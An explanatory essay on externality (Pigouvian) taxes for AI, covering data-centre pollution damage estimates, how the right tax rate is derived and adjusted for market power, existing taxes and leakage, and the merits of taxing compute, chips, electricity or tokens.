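# Setting externality taxes for AI risk, and how industry funding biases the harm estimates behind them

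## What an externality tax on AI is meant to do

An externality is a cost or benefit to people outside a transaction that its price leaves out. An externality tax charges whoever causes such a cost for each unit of the activity, at a rate equal to the harm that unit does to outsiders. Economists also call it a Pigouvian tax, after the British economist Arthur Pigou, who made the case for it in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). Carbon taxes follow the same reasoning. Some economists and lawmakers now want to apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), because building and running AI systems puts costs on people who neither sell nor buy the technology.

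### From factory smoke to data centres

Factory smoke is one of Pigou's own examples. A factory owner weighs coal and wages against sales, and has no reason to count the harm soot does to the neighbours. Pigou listed damaged buildings and vegetables, extra washing and cleaning, and extra artificial light. In 1918 Manchester's Air Pollution Advisory Board estimated part of the cost by comparing the laundry costs of 100 working-class households in Manchester with those of 100 in Harrogate, a cleaner town. The Manchester families spent 7½ pence a week more on fuel and washing materials. Across a city of three quarters of a million people, that came to more than £290,000 a year, not counting labour. These costs do not appear in the factory's accounts, so the factory makes more goods than it would if it bore them, as Helbling (2010) explains in *What Are Externalities?*, an International Monetary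 Fund primer.

The £290,000 is a total, but a tax authority needs the marginal external damage, which is the harm to outsiders, in money, from one more unit of the activity. If one more tonne of coal adds £1 to the neighbours' costs, the tax is £1 a tonne, and the owner will burn that tonne only if it is worth its price plus £1. Some smoke remains, because the tax only stops the factory from burning coal that is worth less to it than the coal costs the factory and its neighbours combined.

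The closest parallel for AI is the data centre, a building full of servers that train and run AI models, among other things. Some of its grid power comes from plants that burn coal or gas. People downwind breathe the fine particles these plants emit, and the carbon dioxide affects later generations. Muller (2026), in *Measuring the Impact of Data Centers in the United States Economy*, estimated the damage from powering about 2,800 American data centres in 2025 at $24.6 billion, with a range of $10 billion to $33 billion. The centres used about 250 terawatt-hours of electricity, so the damage averages roughly 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an average commercial electricity price of 13 cents that year.

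The 10-cent figure covers every kind of data centre, including those that host email or stream films, so AI accounts for only part of the total. It is also an average, and the plants that supply an extra kilowatt-hour may be dirtier or cleaner than the grid as a whole.

Helbling recounts economist Ronald Coase's 1960 argument that the parties to an externality can sometimes strike a bargain instead of relying on a tax. A landlord might pay a factory to cut its smoke, and both would gain if the rise in rents exceeded the payment and the payment exceeded the factory's lost profit. This requires clear property rights, easy negotiation and good information on both sides. A landlord and a factory might reach such a deal, but millions of people downwind of a regional power grid could not, nor could people who are not yet born.

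### Correcting, raising money, redistributing

Many proposals for an "AI tax" are not externality taxes. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) distinguishes the purposes a tax can serve and argues that lawmakers should pick one before designing it. A government may want to correct behaviour, for instance by making data centres use less power. It may want revenue, for general spending or to pay for AI oversight. Or it may want to redistribute gains from the owners of AI companies to everyone else.

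Korinek and Lockwood (2026) make the revenue argument in *The future of tax policy*. They write that about three quarters of US federal revenue comes from labour, and that if AI reduces the demand for workers, this revenue will shrink just when more people need support. They propose taxing consumption more. They oppose taxes on compute, the computing work that trains and runs AI models, at least for now, and compare them to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. (Korinek holds an unpaid seat on the economic advisory council of Anthropic, the AI company; according to the article, Anthropic had no input.) *How Federal Tax Policy Can Address AI* (Wamhoff, Hughes and Frankel, 2026) describes options for redistribution, from higher taxes on capital gains to a levy that the largest AI companies would pay in their own stock.

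Neither of these arguments uses or needs an estimate of damage. A government that wants $50 billion needs to know how large the tax base is and how much the tax will shrink it. A government that wants to redistribute needs to know who has gained. Neither needs to know how many people fall ill from a kilowatt-hour of coal power. An estimate of harm matters only when the tax is meant to correct behaviour, because the rate should then equal the harm. A lower rate lets people keep doing things whose harm to others outweighs their benefits, and a higher rate stops some things that were worth doing.

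The goals of correcting behavior and raising revenue also conflict, as Gordon and Patel point out in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That’s Already Here*. Revenue is the tax rate multiplied by the activity that remains after people adjust. Suppose firms use 100 million units of compute a year and the government charges $1 a unit. The tax raises $95 million if use falls to 95 million units, but only $10 million if use falls to 10 million. A lawmaker who promises both a sharp cut in AI use and a large fund for displaced workers probably can't deliver both.

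An externality tax can still raise a lot of money. If data centres kept buying nearly as much electricity at an extra 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, the charge would bring in close to Muller's full $24.6 billion a year. That money would be a by-product, and its size would not show whether the rate was right. Low revenue is just as ambiguous, because firms may have cut their pollution or moved their servers across a border.

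### Who pays, and who ends up poorer

Every tax has a base (what the authority counts), a rate (the charge per unit of the base) and a taxpayer (whoever is legally liable). It also has an incidence, meaning where the burden finally falls. Suppose data centres were charged 2 cents per kilowatt-hour of electricity they use, a base that Virginia's lawmakers have already approved for a tax of their own. Electricity use is the base, 2 cents per kilowatt-hour is the rate and the data centre's operator is the taxpayer. The operator may then raise the rent on its servers, the AI company renting them may raise its prices, and chatbot customers may end up bearing some of the tax. How much is passed on depends largely on how easily each party can go elsewhere. If the operator's customers have good alternatives, they will leave when the price rises, so the operator has to absorb more of the tax.

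Companies that pass a redistributive tax on to their customers can defeat its purpose, since a levy on wealthy companies may then land on small businesses and poorer users. An externality tax, however, works partly by raising prices. Faivre and Cen describe several ways a firm can respond to a corrective charge: it can do less of the activity, switch to a less harmful method, or pass the cost on. Passing the cost on still reduces the harm if customers buy less at the higher price.

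### Higher bills and the pecuniary effect

AI imposes many costs on outsiders that do not justify an externality tax. Among them are pecuniary effects, which are costs that reach people through ordinary market prices. Writers of Pigou's time argued that a new technology should be charged for the losses of the old one it displaced, so that railway companies would owe something to canal companies. Pigou called this a "somewhat specious fallacy", because whatever the old producers lose when prices fall, the buyers gain. If an AI service halves the price of translation, translators lose income but their clients save money, so the translators' loss is not a loss to society as a whole. It may be a strong reason to help translators through redistribution, but it does not help set the rate of an externality tax.

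Electricity bills are the borderline case. A large data centre bids up the price of power, so households pay more and generators earn more. Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices*, modelled what would happen if developers built all 371 data-centre projects announced for Texas by 2030. In their main case, which uses 2023 weather, household costs rise by 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour in the peak season (other weather years give 1.28 to 2.26 cents). Higher wholesale prices account for 68% of that increase. That part looks pecuniary, because the data centre pays the higher price too and the generators collect what households lose.

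The other 32% comes from regulated charges for new transmission lines, which the rules spread over customers generally. There is a stronger case for calling this an externality, because data centres create the need for the lines and other people pay part of the cost. But a change in electricity tariffs might deal with it more directly than a tax. Ohio's regulator now makes large data centres pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserve, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it.

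*Data Centers and Electricity Bills* (Lee and Schmalz, 2026) shows that a purely pecuniary effect, one that works only through prices, can do real damage. In its model, a new data centre sharply raises the price of power. If households can borrow freely, they get through the expensive period and total welfare stays the same. This result assumes that households eventually get the utilities' extra revenue back, which will not be true of everyone. If lenders instead cap loans at a fraction of a house's value, households have to cut other spending. That pushes house prices down, which tightens the cap and forces further cuts. Moving away would help, but it is expensive. The remedies in the model are a tax on borrowing before the price rise or a return of part of the utilities' revenue during it, not a charge per kilowatt-hour.

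Researchers also disagree about whether data centres raise electricity bills. Fortune (2026) reported that the monitor of PJM, the electricity market covering all or part of 14 mid-Atlantic and Midwestern states, named expected data-centre demand as a primary reason for $23 billion in price increases. But *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) reports that lasting new demand can lower retail prices, because utilities build new equipment and spread their fixed costs over more sales. Lee and Schmalz, writing a few months earlier, thought the data had largely rejected that idea. These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because the study that found lower prices looked at a past period of growth, while the Texas model and the PJM figure concern future demand.

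Faivre and Cen are more willing to call higher bills an externality, arguing that residents pay for demand they did not create. Under the stricter definition, this is a transfer, and the tax should include only the uncharged part of the cost.

### The harms on the list

Faivre and Cen review the harms that people usually call AI externalities. The table lists the main ones, who bears each one, and why it is hard to put a money figure on it.

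| Harm | Who bears it | Obstacle to measuring it |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution and water use | Neighbours, ecosystems, later generations | Varies with place, energy source and cooling method |
| Job loss | Workers, public budgets | Hard to tell from ordinary productivity growth |
| Misinformation | Readers, platforms, public institutions | Diffuse, and rarely traceable to one output |
| Discrimination | People wrongly refused jobs, loans or care | Hard to link to a particular system |
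| Loss of privacy | People whose data enters a model | Often hidden until a leak or misuse |
| Cyberattacks | Victims, operators of infrastructure | Uncertain until somebody misuses a model |
| Catastrophe, such as loss of control over AI or an AI-assisted bioweapon | Everyone, including future generations | Probability and size both speculative |

Some of these harms are much easier to measure than others. Utilities already meter electricity and water, although using a gallon of water does more harm in a dry region than in a wet one, and it is hard to separate AI's share from that of other computing. There is no record of past AI catastrophes from which to calculate a tax rate. A tax authority that charged only for harms it could measure well would charge for carbon and soot, which may not be the largest harms on the list.

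Job loss also raises the pecuniary problem again. Faivre and Cen accept that replacing workers is not in itself an externality and look instead to the spillovers: lost payroll taxes, more spending on social support, and skills that lose their value across many occupations at once. Pigou remarked that if the losses of displaced workers themselves counted as a social cost of the machine, the state could justifiably ban new machinery until the last mechanic with the old skill had died.

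Taxing discrimination and harms to privacy raises an objection beyond the difficulty of measuring them. Putting a price on a violation of someone's rights suggests that a firm may commit it as long as it pays, and Faivre and Cen doubt that such harms belong in a tax at all.

### Who has a stake in the estimate

An externality tax depends on an accurate damage estimate, but the firms that would pay the tax have an incentive to keep that estimate low. Faivre and Cen warn that AI companies are rich and technically skilled, while the workers and residents whom a tax would help are scattered, and they cite evidence linking corporate lobbying to lower effective tax rates. Their examples of influence are narrow tax bases, exemptions, credits and convenient reporting rules. The damage estimate is a less visible target, and perhaps a more valuable one for a corrective tax, because each dollar cut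 from the estimated harm per unit lowers the tax rate by a dollar.

Even for pollution, the harm on the list with the best data, the damage estimate can change a lot without anyone falsifying anything. Muller's $24.6 billion estimate values a tonne of carbon dioxide at about $190. With an earlier US government value of about $50, the same data centres' electricity use does $9.9 billion of damage, and a tax based on that figure would be 60% lower. A company that paid for research favouring the lower value would be taking part in a real scientific dispute while cutting its own tax bill. People who stand to gain from a high estimate can also fund research that favours their side, though they usually have less money to do it.

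## How the right tax rate is calculated

Muller's two damage figures imply tax rates that differ by 60%. How much this matters depends on how a wrong rate affects a market, which is easiest to work out using an invented market with simple numbers.

### The rule and an example

Suppose companies sell an AI service by the unit. Buyers value it differently, and the Qth unit is worth 100 − Q dollars to its buyer, so the 10th is worth $90 and the 50th $50. Each unit costs $40 to supply, and competition keeps the price at that cost. Each unit also does $20 of harm to outsiders.

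Buyers stop when the next unit is worth less to them than its price. That happens where 100 − Q = 40, so the market produces 60 units. But the 60th unit costs society $60, counting the harm, and is worth only $40 to its buyer, a net loss of $20. The 50th unit results in a net loss of $10. The 40th is worth $60 and costs $60, and every unit before it is worth more than it costs, so the best quantity is 40.

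The losses on the 20 surplus units rise steadily from zero to $20. On a graph they form a triangle with an area of ½ × 20 × 20 = $200. This is the deadweight loss, the net benefit society loses when there is too much or too little of an activity.

A tax of $20 a unit removes this loss by raising the price to $60, so buyers stop at the 40th unit. Those 40 units still do $800 of harm, but each is worth at least its cost, including the harm. The $800 the government collects is not a loss to society, because it only moves from buyers to the treasury.

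The same reasoning works without the particular numbers. Jacobsen, Knittel and colleagues (2018), in *The Use of Regression Statistics to Analyze Imperfect Pricing Policies*, derive the rule for many products at once, and with one product the argument is short. Write t for the tax, h for the harm per unit and W for society's total net benefit. If the tax goes up slightly, some units disappear. The buyer of each one valued it at its price including the tax, and the seller spent t less than that to supply it. Society therefore gives up t of value and avoids h of harm on each unit, so that

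dW/dt = (t − h) × dQ/dt

Here dQ/dt, the change in quantity per dollar of tax, is negative. Raising the tax makes society better off while t is below h and worse off once t is above h, so the total is greatest when t = h.

Buyers' responsiveness to the tax, dQ/dt, does not affect the right rate. If the harm per unit is constant, an authority that knows it can set the right tax without knowing the best quantity or who should cut back. A regulator who sets quotas needs to know both. The CORE Econ textbook unit *Market successes and failures* gives the example of banana plantations that pollute water fishermen depend on, and that produce 80,000 tons where 38,000 would be efficient. A regulator could cap the total at 38,000, but would have to decide how much each plantation may grow, which is difficult if the plantations differ in size.

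### Which unit's harm to measure

In many cases the harm per unit changes with the amount of activity. Suppose the Qth unit does Q/2 dollars of harm instead of a flat $20, perhaps because each extra unit draws on a dirtier power plant. The best quantity is still 40, because the 40th unit is worth $60 and costs $40 plus $20 of harm. The right tax is therefore still $20. But a researcher who measured the harm of the last unit sold today, the 60th, would find $30. A $30 tax would cut output to 30 units, ten fewer than the best quantity, and lose $75 of net benefit.

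The right tax equals the harm from the last unit produced once the tax has taken effect, so it is a mistake to measure that harm beforehand. Jacobsen and colleagues state the condition as knowing the marginal damage "at the optimal quantity". An authority can find the right rate by repeatedly re-measuring the last unit's harm and resetting the tax to match. If it started at $30, it would move the tax to $15, then $22.50, then $18.75, and close in on $20.

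Setting the tax at average damage causes a different error. In this version of the market, today's 60 units do $900 of harm in total, or $15 each. A tax of $15 would leave output at 45 units, which is too high. The average understates marginal damage when harm per unit rises with quantity, as it does here, and overstates it when the first units do most of the harm. Muller's 10-cent average would therefore need adjusting before it could be used as a tax rate.

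### What a wrong rate costs

With the harm back at a constant $20 a unit, the table shows the result of each tax rate.

| Tax per unit | Units sold | Deadweight loss |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | 60 | $200 |
| $10 | 50 | $50 |
| $20 | 40 | $0 |
| $30 | 30 | $50 |
| $40 | 20 | $200 |
| $60 | 0 | $800 |

A tax that is $10 too low leaves ten units too many, each a small net loss, while a tax that is $10 too high removes ten units that were worth having, and either error loses $50. Doubling the error to $20 doubles both the number of wrong units and the average loss on each, so the total loss quadruples. When the curves are straight lines, the loss is half the square of the error, multiplied by the number of units that buyers give up per extra dollar (one, in this market).

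Small errors in the rate therefore lose little of the gain. A rate 25% too low or too high, $15 or $25 here, loses only about 6% of the $200 that the right tax would gain. A tax at half the right rate still achieves three quarters of the gain, but a tax at twice the right rate achieves none of it, and any higher tax is worse than no tax.

The carbon values behind Muller's figures are far enough apart for this to matter. Suppose demand for data-centre electricity is a straight line and the average damage is close to the marginal damage. If $190 a tonne is right and the authority uses $50, society loses about 36% of the gain from the right tax. If $50 is right and the authority uses $190, the rate is about two and a half times the harm, and the loss is more than twice what it would be with no tax. The authority's best choice still depends on how likely each value is to be right.

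Economic Forces' *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), a newsletter article, objects to taxing compute on the grounds that deadweight loss grows with the square of the tax rate. That is correct for a tax on something harmless. If the service in the example did no outside harm, a $20 tax would cost society $200. But because each unit does $20 of harm, the same tax gains society $200, and raising the rate causes a loss only above $20. The article also argues that AI's benefits to outsiders might push the right rate below zero, which raises the separate question of which benefits belong in the calculation.

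### When someone already pays for part of the harm

In several circumstances, the right tax rate differs from the harm per unit. Most of them lower the rate, so companies facing the tax have a reason to argue that each of those applies.

The simplest adjustment is for harm the seller already pays for, since the tax should cover only the rest. Suppose the courts make the seller pay victims the full $20, but only 40% of victims can prove their case. The seller expects to pay $8 per unit, so the right tax is $12. Only payments that rise with output reduce the tax, because a one-off fine or a fixed insurance premium does not change the cost of selling one more unit.

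An existing carbon price works the same way. If $12 of the $20 is carbon damage and power plants already pay for half of it, the tax should be $14. A $20 tax would bring the total charge to $26 and cost society $18. Where the government fixes power plants' total carbon emissions, as in a cap-and-trade scheme, the deduction could be larger because one plant's extra emissions force another to emit less. An extra unit of AI service may then add no carbon, leaving only the other $8 to tax.

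*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) applies this logic to layoffs. In their model, a firm that replaces a worker with AI saves on wages, but the worker then spends less on the goods that the firm and its rivals sell. Suppose a task pays $100, workers spend half their income in the sector, and new jobs or benefits replace 30% of the lost pay. Automating the task removes 0.5 × 0.7 × $100 = $35 of spending. If five equal firms share the market, the firm that automates loses a fifth of that, or $7, and the tax should equal the $28 its rivals lose. A firm with no rivals loses the whole $35 itself, so it should pay no tax.

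The $28 is probably not an externality in the strict sense. In the basic version of the model, output does not change, so firms lose revenue only because prices fall, and the remaining buyers pay less. The model includes owners' profits and workers' incomes but not the buyers' savings. Much of the loss therefore looks like a pecuniary effect.

### When sellers have market power

The rule assumes that competition keeps prices at cost. In 1969 the economist James Buchanan pointed out that a monopolist already produces too little, because it holds back output to keep its price up, and a tax makes the shortage worse.

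A monopolist in the same market would sell 30 units at $70, because each further sale would bring in less than $40 once it had cut its price to all buyers. That is 10 units below the best quantity of 40 and causes a $50 loss to society. Adding the full $20 tax would cut output to 20 units and raise the loss to $200. The monopolist would produce the right amount only if the government paid it $20 a unit.

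Most markets are less extreme. For these, O'Connell and Smith's *Optimal sin taxation and market power* subtracts the seller's margin over cost from the harm, then adds back an amount for the margins on whatever buyers switch to. If each unit does $20 of harm and sellers earn $8 on it, the tax falls from $20 to $12. If half the lost sales go to an untaxed product that earns $6 a unit, the tax rises by $3 to $15.

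O'Connell and Smith estimated these quantities for sugary drinks in the UK and found that makers charge about twice what an extra drink costs to produce. The most efficient tax was 4.2 pence per 10 ounces, but a government that ignored market power would have chosen 12 pence. For AI, the deduction would depend on what the authority taxes, because chips, cloud computing and chatbot subscriptions come from different sellers, whose margins may differ greatly.

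### When other taxes are already in place

Wage taxes lead some people to work less. Economists measure this damage with the marginal cost of public funds, the cost to society of raising one more dollar of tax. A value of 1.3 means an extra dollar of revenue costs the public $1.30. A tax on AI services raises prices, so an hour's wage buys slightly less, which discourages work further.

In 1975 the economist Agnar Sandmo proposed dividing the harm by the marginal cost of public funds, which in the example gives $20 ÷ 1.3, or about $15.40. *Pigou meets Mirrlees* (Jacobs and de Mooij, 2015) shows that this turns a damage estimate of $33 a tonne into a carbon tax of about $25. Bovenberg and de Mooij had similarly written in 1994 that the best pollution tax "typically lies below the Pigouvian tax" when other taxes already distort the economy.

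Jacobs and de Mooij argue against making this adjustment as a general rule. The earlier models treat everyone as identical. If people were identical, nobody would need redistribution, and the government could charge each person the same amount, which would not discourage work. Real governments tax wages because people differ in what they can earn. In a well-designed system, a slightly higher wage tax does as much good by redistributing income as it does harm by discouraging work. The marginal cost of public funds is then 1, and the right tax in the example is $20 again. In a system that redistributes too much or too little, the right tax can be higher or lower than $20.

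Even if the discount is justified, it does not always mean a low tax. *Second-Best Pollution Taxes* explains that the discount applies to the gap between the tax on a harmful good and the tax on harmless ones. If ordinary goods already carry a $10 tax, a gap of $15.40 brings the total tax on the AI service to $25.40, which is more than the harm it does. Anyone claiming the discount should therefore have to show that it fits the country's tax system.

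### When the activity moves abroad

A tax in one country can push activity into another. Economic Forces predicts that a tax on compute in the United States alone would send training runs to Canada, the Gulf states or other places with cheap electricity and lower taxes. This matters for the tax rate if the activity still does harm after it moves, as carbon dioxide emissions do.

Suppose for every ten units the tax removes at home, four reappear abroad and do the same $20 of harm each. Removing a unit at home then prevents $20 − 0.4 × $20 = $12 of harm, and the best domestic tax is $12. If the foreign servers run on dirtier power and do $30 of harm per unit, the rate falls to $8. Soot and noise stay near the servers, so a government that counts only its own residents would make no deduction for them.

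A government that could charge the same $20 on services supplied from abroad would remove the advantage of moving, so it could keep the full rate at home instead of lowering it. A government could also return part of the tax to firms in proportion to their output, which keeps the reward for cleaner methods but weakens the reason to leave. Fowlie and Reguant (2020), in *Mitigating Emissions Leakage in Incomplete Carbon Markets*, calculate how large such payments should be for each industry, using past differences in energy prices to predict how a carbon price would affect each one.

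Market power and the movement of production abroad can together reduce the best tax to zero. Fowlie, Reguant and Ryan (2013), in *Market-Based Emissions Regulation and Industry Dynamics*, studied American cement, a highly concentrated industry that faces foreign competition in coastal markets. They used a model estimated from 25 years of data to simulate a carbon price. At a damage estimate of $21 a tonne, the best carbon price was zero. Charging the full $21 caused a loss of more than a billion dollars, largely because cement makers closed plants or let them shrink, which left fewer competitors. When the simulation held plants fixed, the loss was small. At a damage estimate of $55, a carbon price could be beneficial, but only if it differed from the full $55.

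The cement result is evidence against Oates and Strassmann's 1984 argument that the gains from a pollution tax would usually be much larger than any losses from market power. It may not apply to AI, because cement is a heavy, uniform product whose production emits a lot of carbon per tonne, and cloud computing may respond differently to a tax.

### One rate for units that do unequal harm

The calculation so far applies when every unit does the same harm, but a real tax usually has to charge one rate for units that do different amounts of harm. For example, a kilowatt-hour from a coal plant near a city does more damage than one from a dam, but a simple electricity tax charges the same rate for both.

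Imagine two groups of data centres, one on a dirty grid where each unit of electricity does $30 of harm and one on a clean grid where it does $10. The two groups use equal amounts, so the average harm is $20. Now suppose that each dollar of tax makes the dirty group use three units less and the clean group one unit less. The best single rate is

(3 × $30 + 1 × $10) ÷ 4 = $25

If the clean group is more responsive, the same calculation gives (1 × $30 + 3 × $10) ÷ 4 = $15. Total and average harm today are the same in both cases.

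Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that the best single charge for a congested facility such as a road is an average of the harms, with each user's harm weighted by how strongly that user's demand responds to the price. These weights are needed because a tax reduces harm only by discouraging use. If a toll mainly takes clean cars off the road, it is less useful and should be lower, as Struyven (2012) explains in *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing*, a set of MIT course notes. Weighting each group's harm by how much the group uses, which is the natural thing to do with a total damage figure, gives the right tax only if harm and responsiveness are unrelated.

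Even the best single rate leaves some loss. In the first case above, separate taxes of $30 and $10 would remove the entire $1,400 deadweight loss, while a single $25 tax would leave $150 of it. Real taxes can leave a much larger share. Knittel and Sandler (2018), in *The Welfare Impact of Second-Best Uniform-Pigouvian Taxation*, found that the best gasoline tax would remove less than a third of the deadweight loss from vehicle pollution, because cars that burn the same fuel pollute very differently and their owners respond differently to fuel prices.

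Jacobsen and colleagues give a way to predict how well a tax on a stand-in for harm will work. Their method plots each product's true harm against whatever the authority can tax and fits a line through the points. Under certain assumptions, including that products with similar errors in their tax rates are not especially close substitutes, that line is the best available tax schedule. The share of the variation in harm that the line explains, known as R², then equals the share of the possible improvement over a flat tax that the schedule would achieve.

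In their study of cars, a policy based on an old and noisy laboratory test of fuel economy still captured more than 95% of the gain, because the test's errors were close to random. Fuel-economy rules that ignore how many miles each model travels in its lifetime achieve only a quarter to a third of the gain, since two models with the same rating can emit very different amounts of carbon over their lifetimes. This suggests that a somewhat noisy electricity meter would be a minor problem for an AI tax, but a tax base unrelated to some major source of harm would be a serious one.

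The weighted average has one further exception. Diamond's formula assumes that each person's demand depends only on the price, but people also use a road more when it is less crowded. If heavy polluters respond little to the toll but strongly to traffic, a higher toll clears the road for them, and the best toll is lower than the weighted average. Struyven gives a two-driver example in which the best toll is zero, even though each driver harms the other. A tax on an overloaded power grid might have a similar effect if it drove off cost-sensitive operators and made room for dirtier ones waiting for a connection.

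## Choosing what to tax: compute, chips, electricity, tokens or revenue

A carbon tax needs only one rate, because a tonne of carbon dioxide does about the same damage whoever emits it. AI has no equivalent unit. Its pollution comes from running servers, its effect on jobs depends on what customers do with the output, and some of the catastrophic risk may come from training a more capable model. A tax base that closely tracks one of these harms may be nearly useless for the others. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists taxes on things as different as data centres' water use and layoffs, but most of the debate is about five bases: training compute, chips, electricity, tokens and revenue.

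### Training compute

A tax on training compute would be based on the number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or individual additions and multiplications, that a developer uses to train a model. The developer would report the total, and the cloud company renting out the servers could check it. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), which mainly argues for taxing tokens, notes that the big cloud companies already record how much compute each customer uses and whether it goes to training. The EU's AI Act and a 2023 US executive order both used training-compute thresholds as a rough sign of how capable, and so how risky, a model is.

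Compute may be a good enough indicator of risk for a threshold, which only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. But the rate of a compute tax has to match the harm done by each extra FLOP, and that harm keeps changing.

The harm per FLOP changes partly because developers find ways to get the same ability from less compute. Suppose a model that can help with serious cyberattacks takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today, and better methods cut that to 10²⁵ in two years. The model would be just as dangerous, but a fixed tax per FLOP would collect a tenth as much. The authority could raise the rate tenfold, but it would first have to find out how much the methods had improved, and companies have good reason to keep that secret.

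Sammet and Wale proposed a tax meant to slow progress towards human-level AI. The fee would be based on the number of parameters in a model (the adjustable numbers that training sets) multiplied by the bytes of data used to train it. If a company found a way to reach a dangerous ability with half the parameters, a $1 trillion fee would drop to $500 billion, which is still more than anyone would pay. They also considered a fee that rises much more steeply with size, so that small models pay very little. A similar improvement could then shrink the fee by a factor of a million. Targeting the biggest models more narrowly therefore makes a tax easier to avoid through efficiency gains.

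Companies can also train a small model to imitate a large one's answers, a technique called distillation, which gives the small model some of the large one's ability for a fraction of the compute. If the large model took 10²⁶ FLOP to train and the small one 10²⁴, a tax per FLOP on the small one is 1% of the tax on the large one, but the small one may be much more than 1% as dangerous. Taxing the large model's developer doesn't solve this, since the company doing the copying may be a competitor that only paid for the answers.

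The harm from training a model also depends on the order in which companies reach a new ability. A commenter on Sammet and Wale's proposal pointed out that 1,000 motorists do 1,000 times the harm of one, whereas the first company to train a model at a new level probably adds more risk than the companies that catch up later. Suppose the first model adds $10 billion of expected harm and four later ones, trained with the same compute, add $1 billion each. A tax set at the average, $2.8 billion, would charge the leader 28% of the harm it does and each follower almost three times the harm it does. The weighted-average rule for a single rate would give an even lower tax if the leader is the company least responsive to the tax, as seems likely.

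The commenter suggested taxing only models above some fraction, such as 30%, of the size of the largest existing one, but doubted that a tax was the right tool at all. Perhaps five companies, and at most 20, could advance the frontier, so an international body could require each to get permission. Taxes are most useful when there are too many polluters to deal with one by one.

How much the order should count depends on the type of risk. If the danger is a race towards systems nobody can control, the leader probably causes most of the harm. If the danger is that a model helps someone build a biological weapon, each new company that offers that ability with weaker safeguards adds risk, and a follower that publishes its model for anyone to download could add more than the leader did. A tax on training compute doesn't distinguish between these cases.

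A compute tax is also hard to write into law. The economist Brian Albrecht asks in his newsletter, Economic Forces, whether taxable compute would include a chip rendering a video game or a laptop running code. Companies would relabel their work to avoid a narrow definition, and a broad one would tax everything with a processor. A company could also avoid the tax by training its model in another country.

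### Chips

Chips are easier to count because few companies make the advanced processors used for AI, and customs officers can check what crosses the border. Ramzanali lists two options, a tax on computer equipment paid by data-centre operators and a tariff or export fee on AI chips paid by importers and exporters. The US government has already made a deal of the second kind, tying export licences for Nvidia and AMD chips to a 15% share of the revenue from selling them in China. SAN's *‘ULTIMATE wealth tax’* reported that this could bring in up to $3 billion in a year.

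The number of chips in a country is a fair guide to how much AI its companies could train or run, but a poor guide to the harm they do. A tax on chips charges the owner the same for a chip that runs day and night as for one that sits idle. Once the owner has paid, the tax gives no reason to use the chip less or run it where the electricity is cleaner. It may also encourage companies to keep older chips for longer, and those use more electricity for the same work.

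The easiest way to avoid a national chip tax is to buy or rent the chips abroad. Irwin and colleagues favour an international register of advanced chips, an idea from earlier research. With a register, governments would at least know who owns the chips.

### Data-centre electricity

Electricity is the easiest of the five bases to measure. Under the Virginia General Assembly's *Data Center Electricity Consumption Tax* (2026), operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour their data centres use between July 2026 and July 2028. Utilities list the tax separately on the bill. Operators that generate their own power report their usage quarterly to the state's environment department and pay the tax directly, so they cannot avoid it by building a private gas plant.

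Of the five, electricity is closest to the cause of the pollution. A company that installs more efficient servers cuts both its tax and its emissions. But an electricity tax matches emissions only on average. Haner, in *Data Centers Will Pay Same Tax on Solar Power as on Coal*, complains that Virginia taxes both at the same rate, though this is sometimes justified. If a data centre buys the output of an existing solar farm that used to supply homes, a gas plant may have to supply the homes instead, and the extra pollution is much the same as if the data centre had bought gas power. If the operator pays for new panels that nobody would otherwise have built, the tax does overcharge it and gives it no reward for building them.

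A charge on emissions would avoid this problem. Virginia was due to rejoin a regional carbon market in July 2026, the month its electricity tax began. Power plants in that market have to pay for their carbon emissions, which lowers the right externality tax on data centres.

Electricity use is a very poor measure of job losses or cybercrime from AI. A server uses about as much power to write a fraudulent email as an honest one. An electricity tax also falls on computing unrelated to AI.

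Operators can avoid a state tax by building in another state. They could avoid a national tax by building abroad or by keeping each site under any size threshold. The *Data Center Community Reinvestment Act of 2026*, a House bill from Representative Andrea Salinas, would charge 1 cent per kilowatt-hour at sites above one megawatt. That threshold is so low for AI data centres that splitting one into exempt sites would probably cost more than the tax.

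### Tokens

A token tax applies when somebody runs a finished model, which is called inference. Companies already count the tokens a model reads and writes so they can bill for them, and Representative Greg Casar of Texas gives these records as his practical reason for taxing tokens.

Irwin and colleagues propose a percentage surcharge on token sales. With a 10% tax, a company that bills a customer $1 for tokens owes the government 10 cents. The tax goes to the customer's country, wherever the servers are, so a company can't avoid it by moving a data centre to a low-tax country. Countries that use AI but have no AI companies would also get revenue. The tax is meant to make up for lost taxes on wages and to put human and machine labour on an equal footing. OnLabor reports that Bill Gates and executives at the investment firm Bridgewater make a similar case. A business that pays for tokens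 is in effect paying a wage to a machine, but it owes payroll tax only on people's wages.

Companies could cheat in several ways. There is often more than one valid way to split a text into tokens, so a company could report the lowest count. It could report a cheaper model than the one it ran. Many models also produce hidden "reasoning" tokens before they answer, which an outside auditor cannot see. Irwin and colleagues therefore want the cloud company that hosts the model to check the count, using up to three methods:

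1. The cloud company counts tokens from its own logs, and the tax authority compares the result with the AI company's report.
2. If nobody can verify the count, the AI company pays a "norm" rate, based on the average number of tokens that a model of its type uses each time it runs. Norway has used norm rates against tax evasion.
3. If that fails too, the AI company has to show outside auditors how the model generates its output, so that they can confirm the number.

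Irwin and colleagues accept that the first two methods still depend on unsolved technical problems. For now only the third would work, and companies will resist it because it exposes trade secrets. Companies such as Google, which make models and run them on their own servers, would be checking their own tax returns. Irwin and colleagues would put the same duties on these companies, but that wouldn't make the check independent. A business that runs a downloaded open model on its own machines has no cloud company to report on it.

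Much of this trouble comes from counting tokens unnecessarily. If the rate is a percentage of the bill, the authority can work from invoices, as it does with any sales tax. Token counts matter only where there is no bill, for example when a company gives its chatbot away or uses the model internally.

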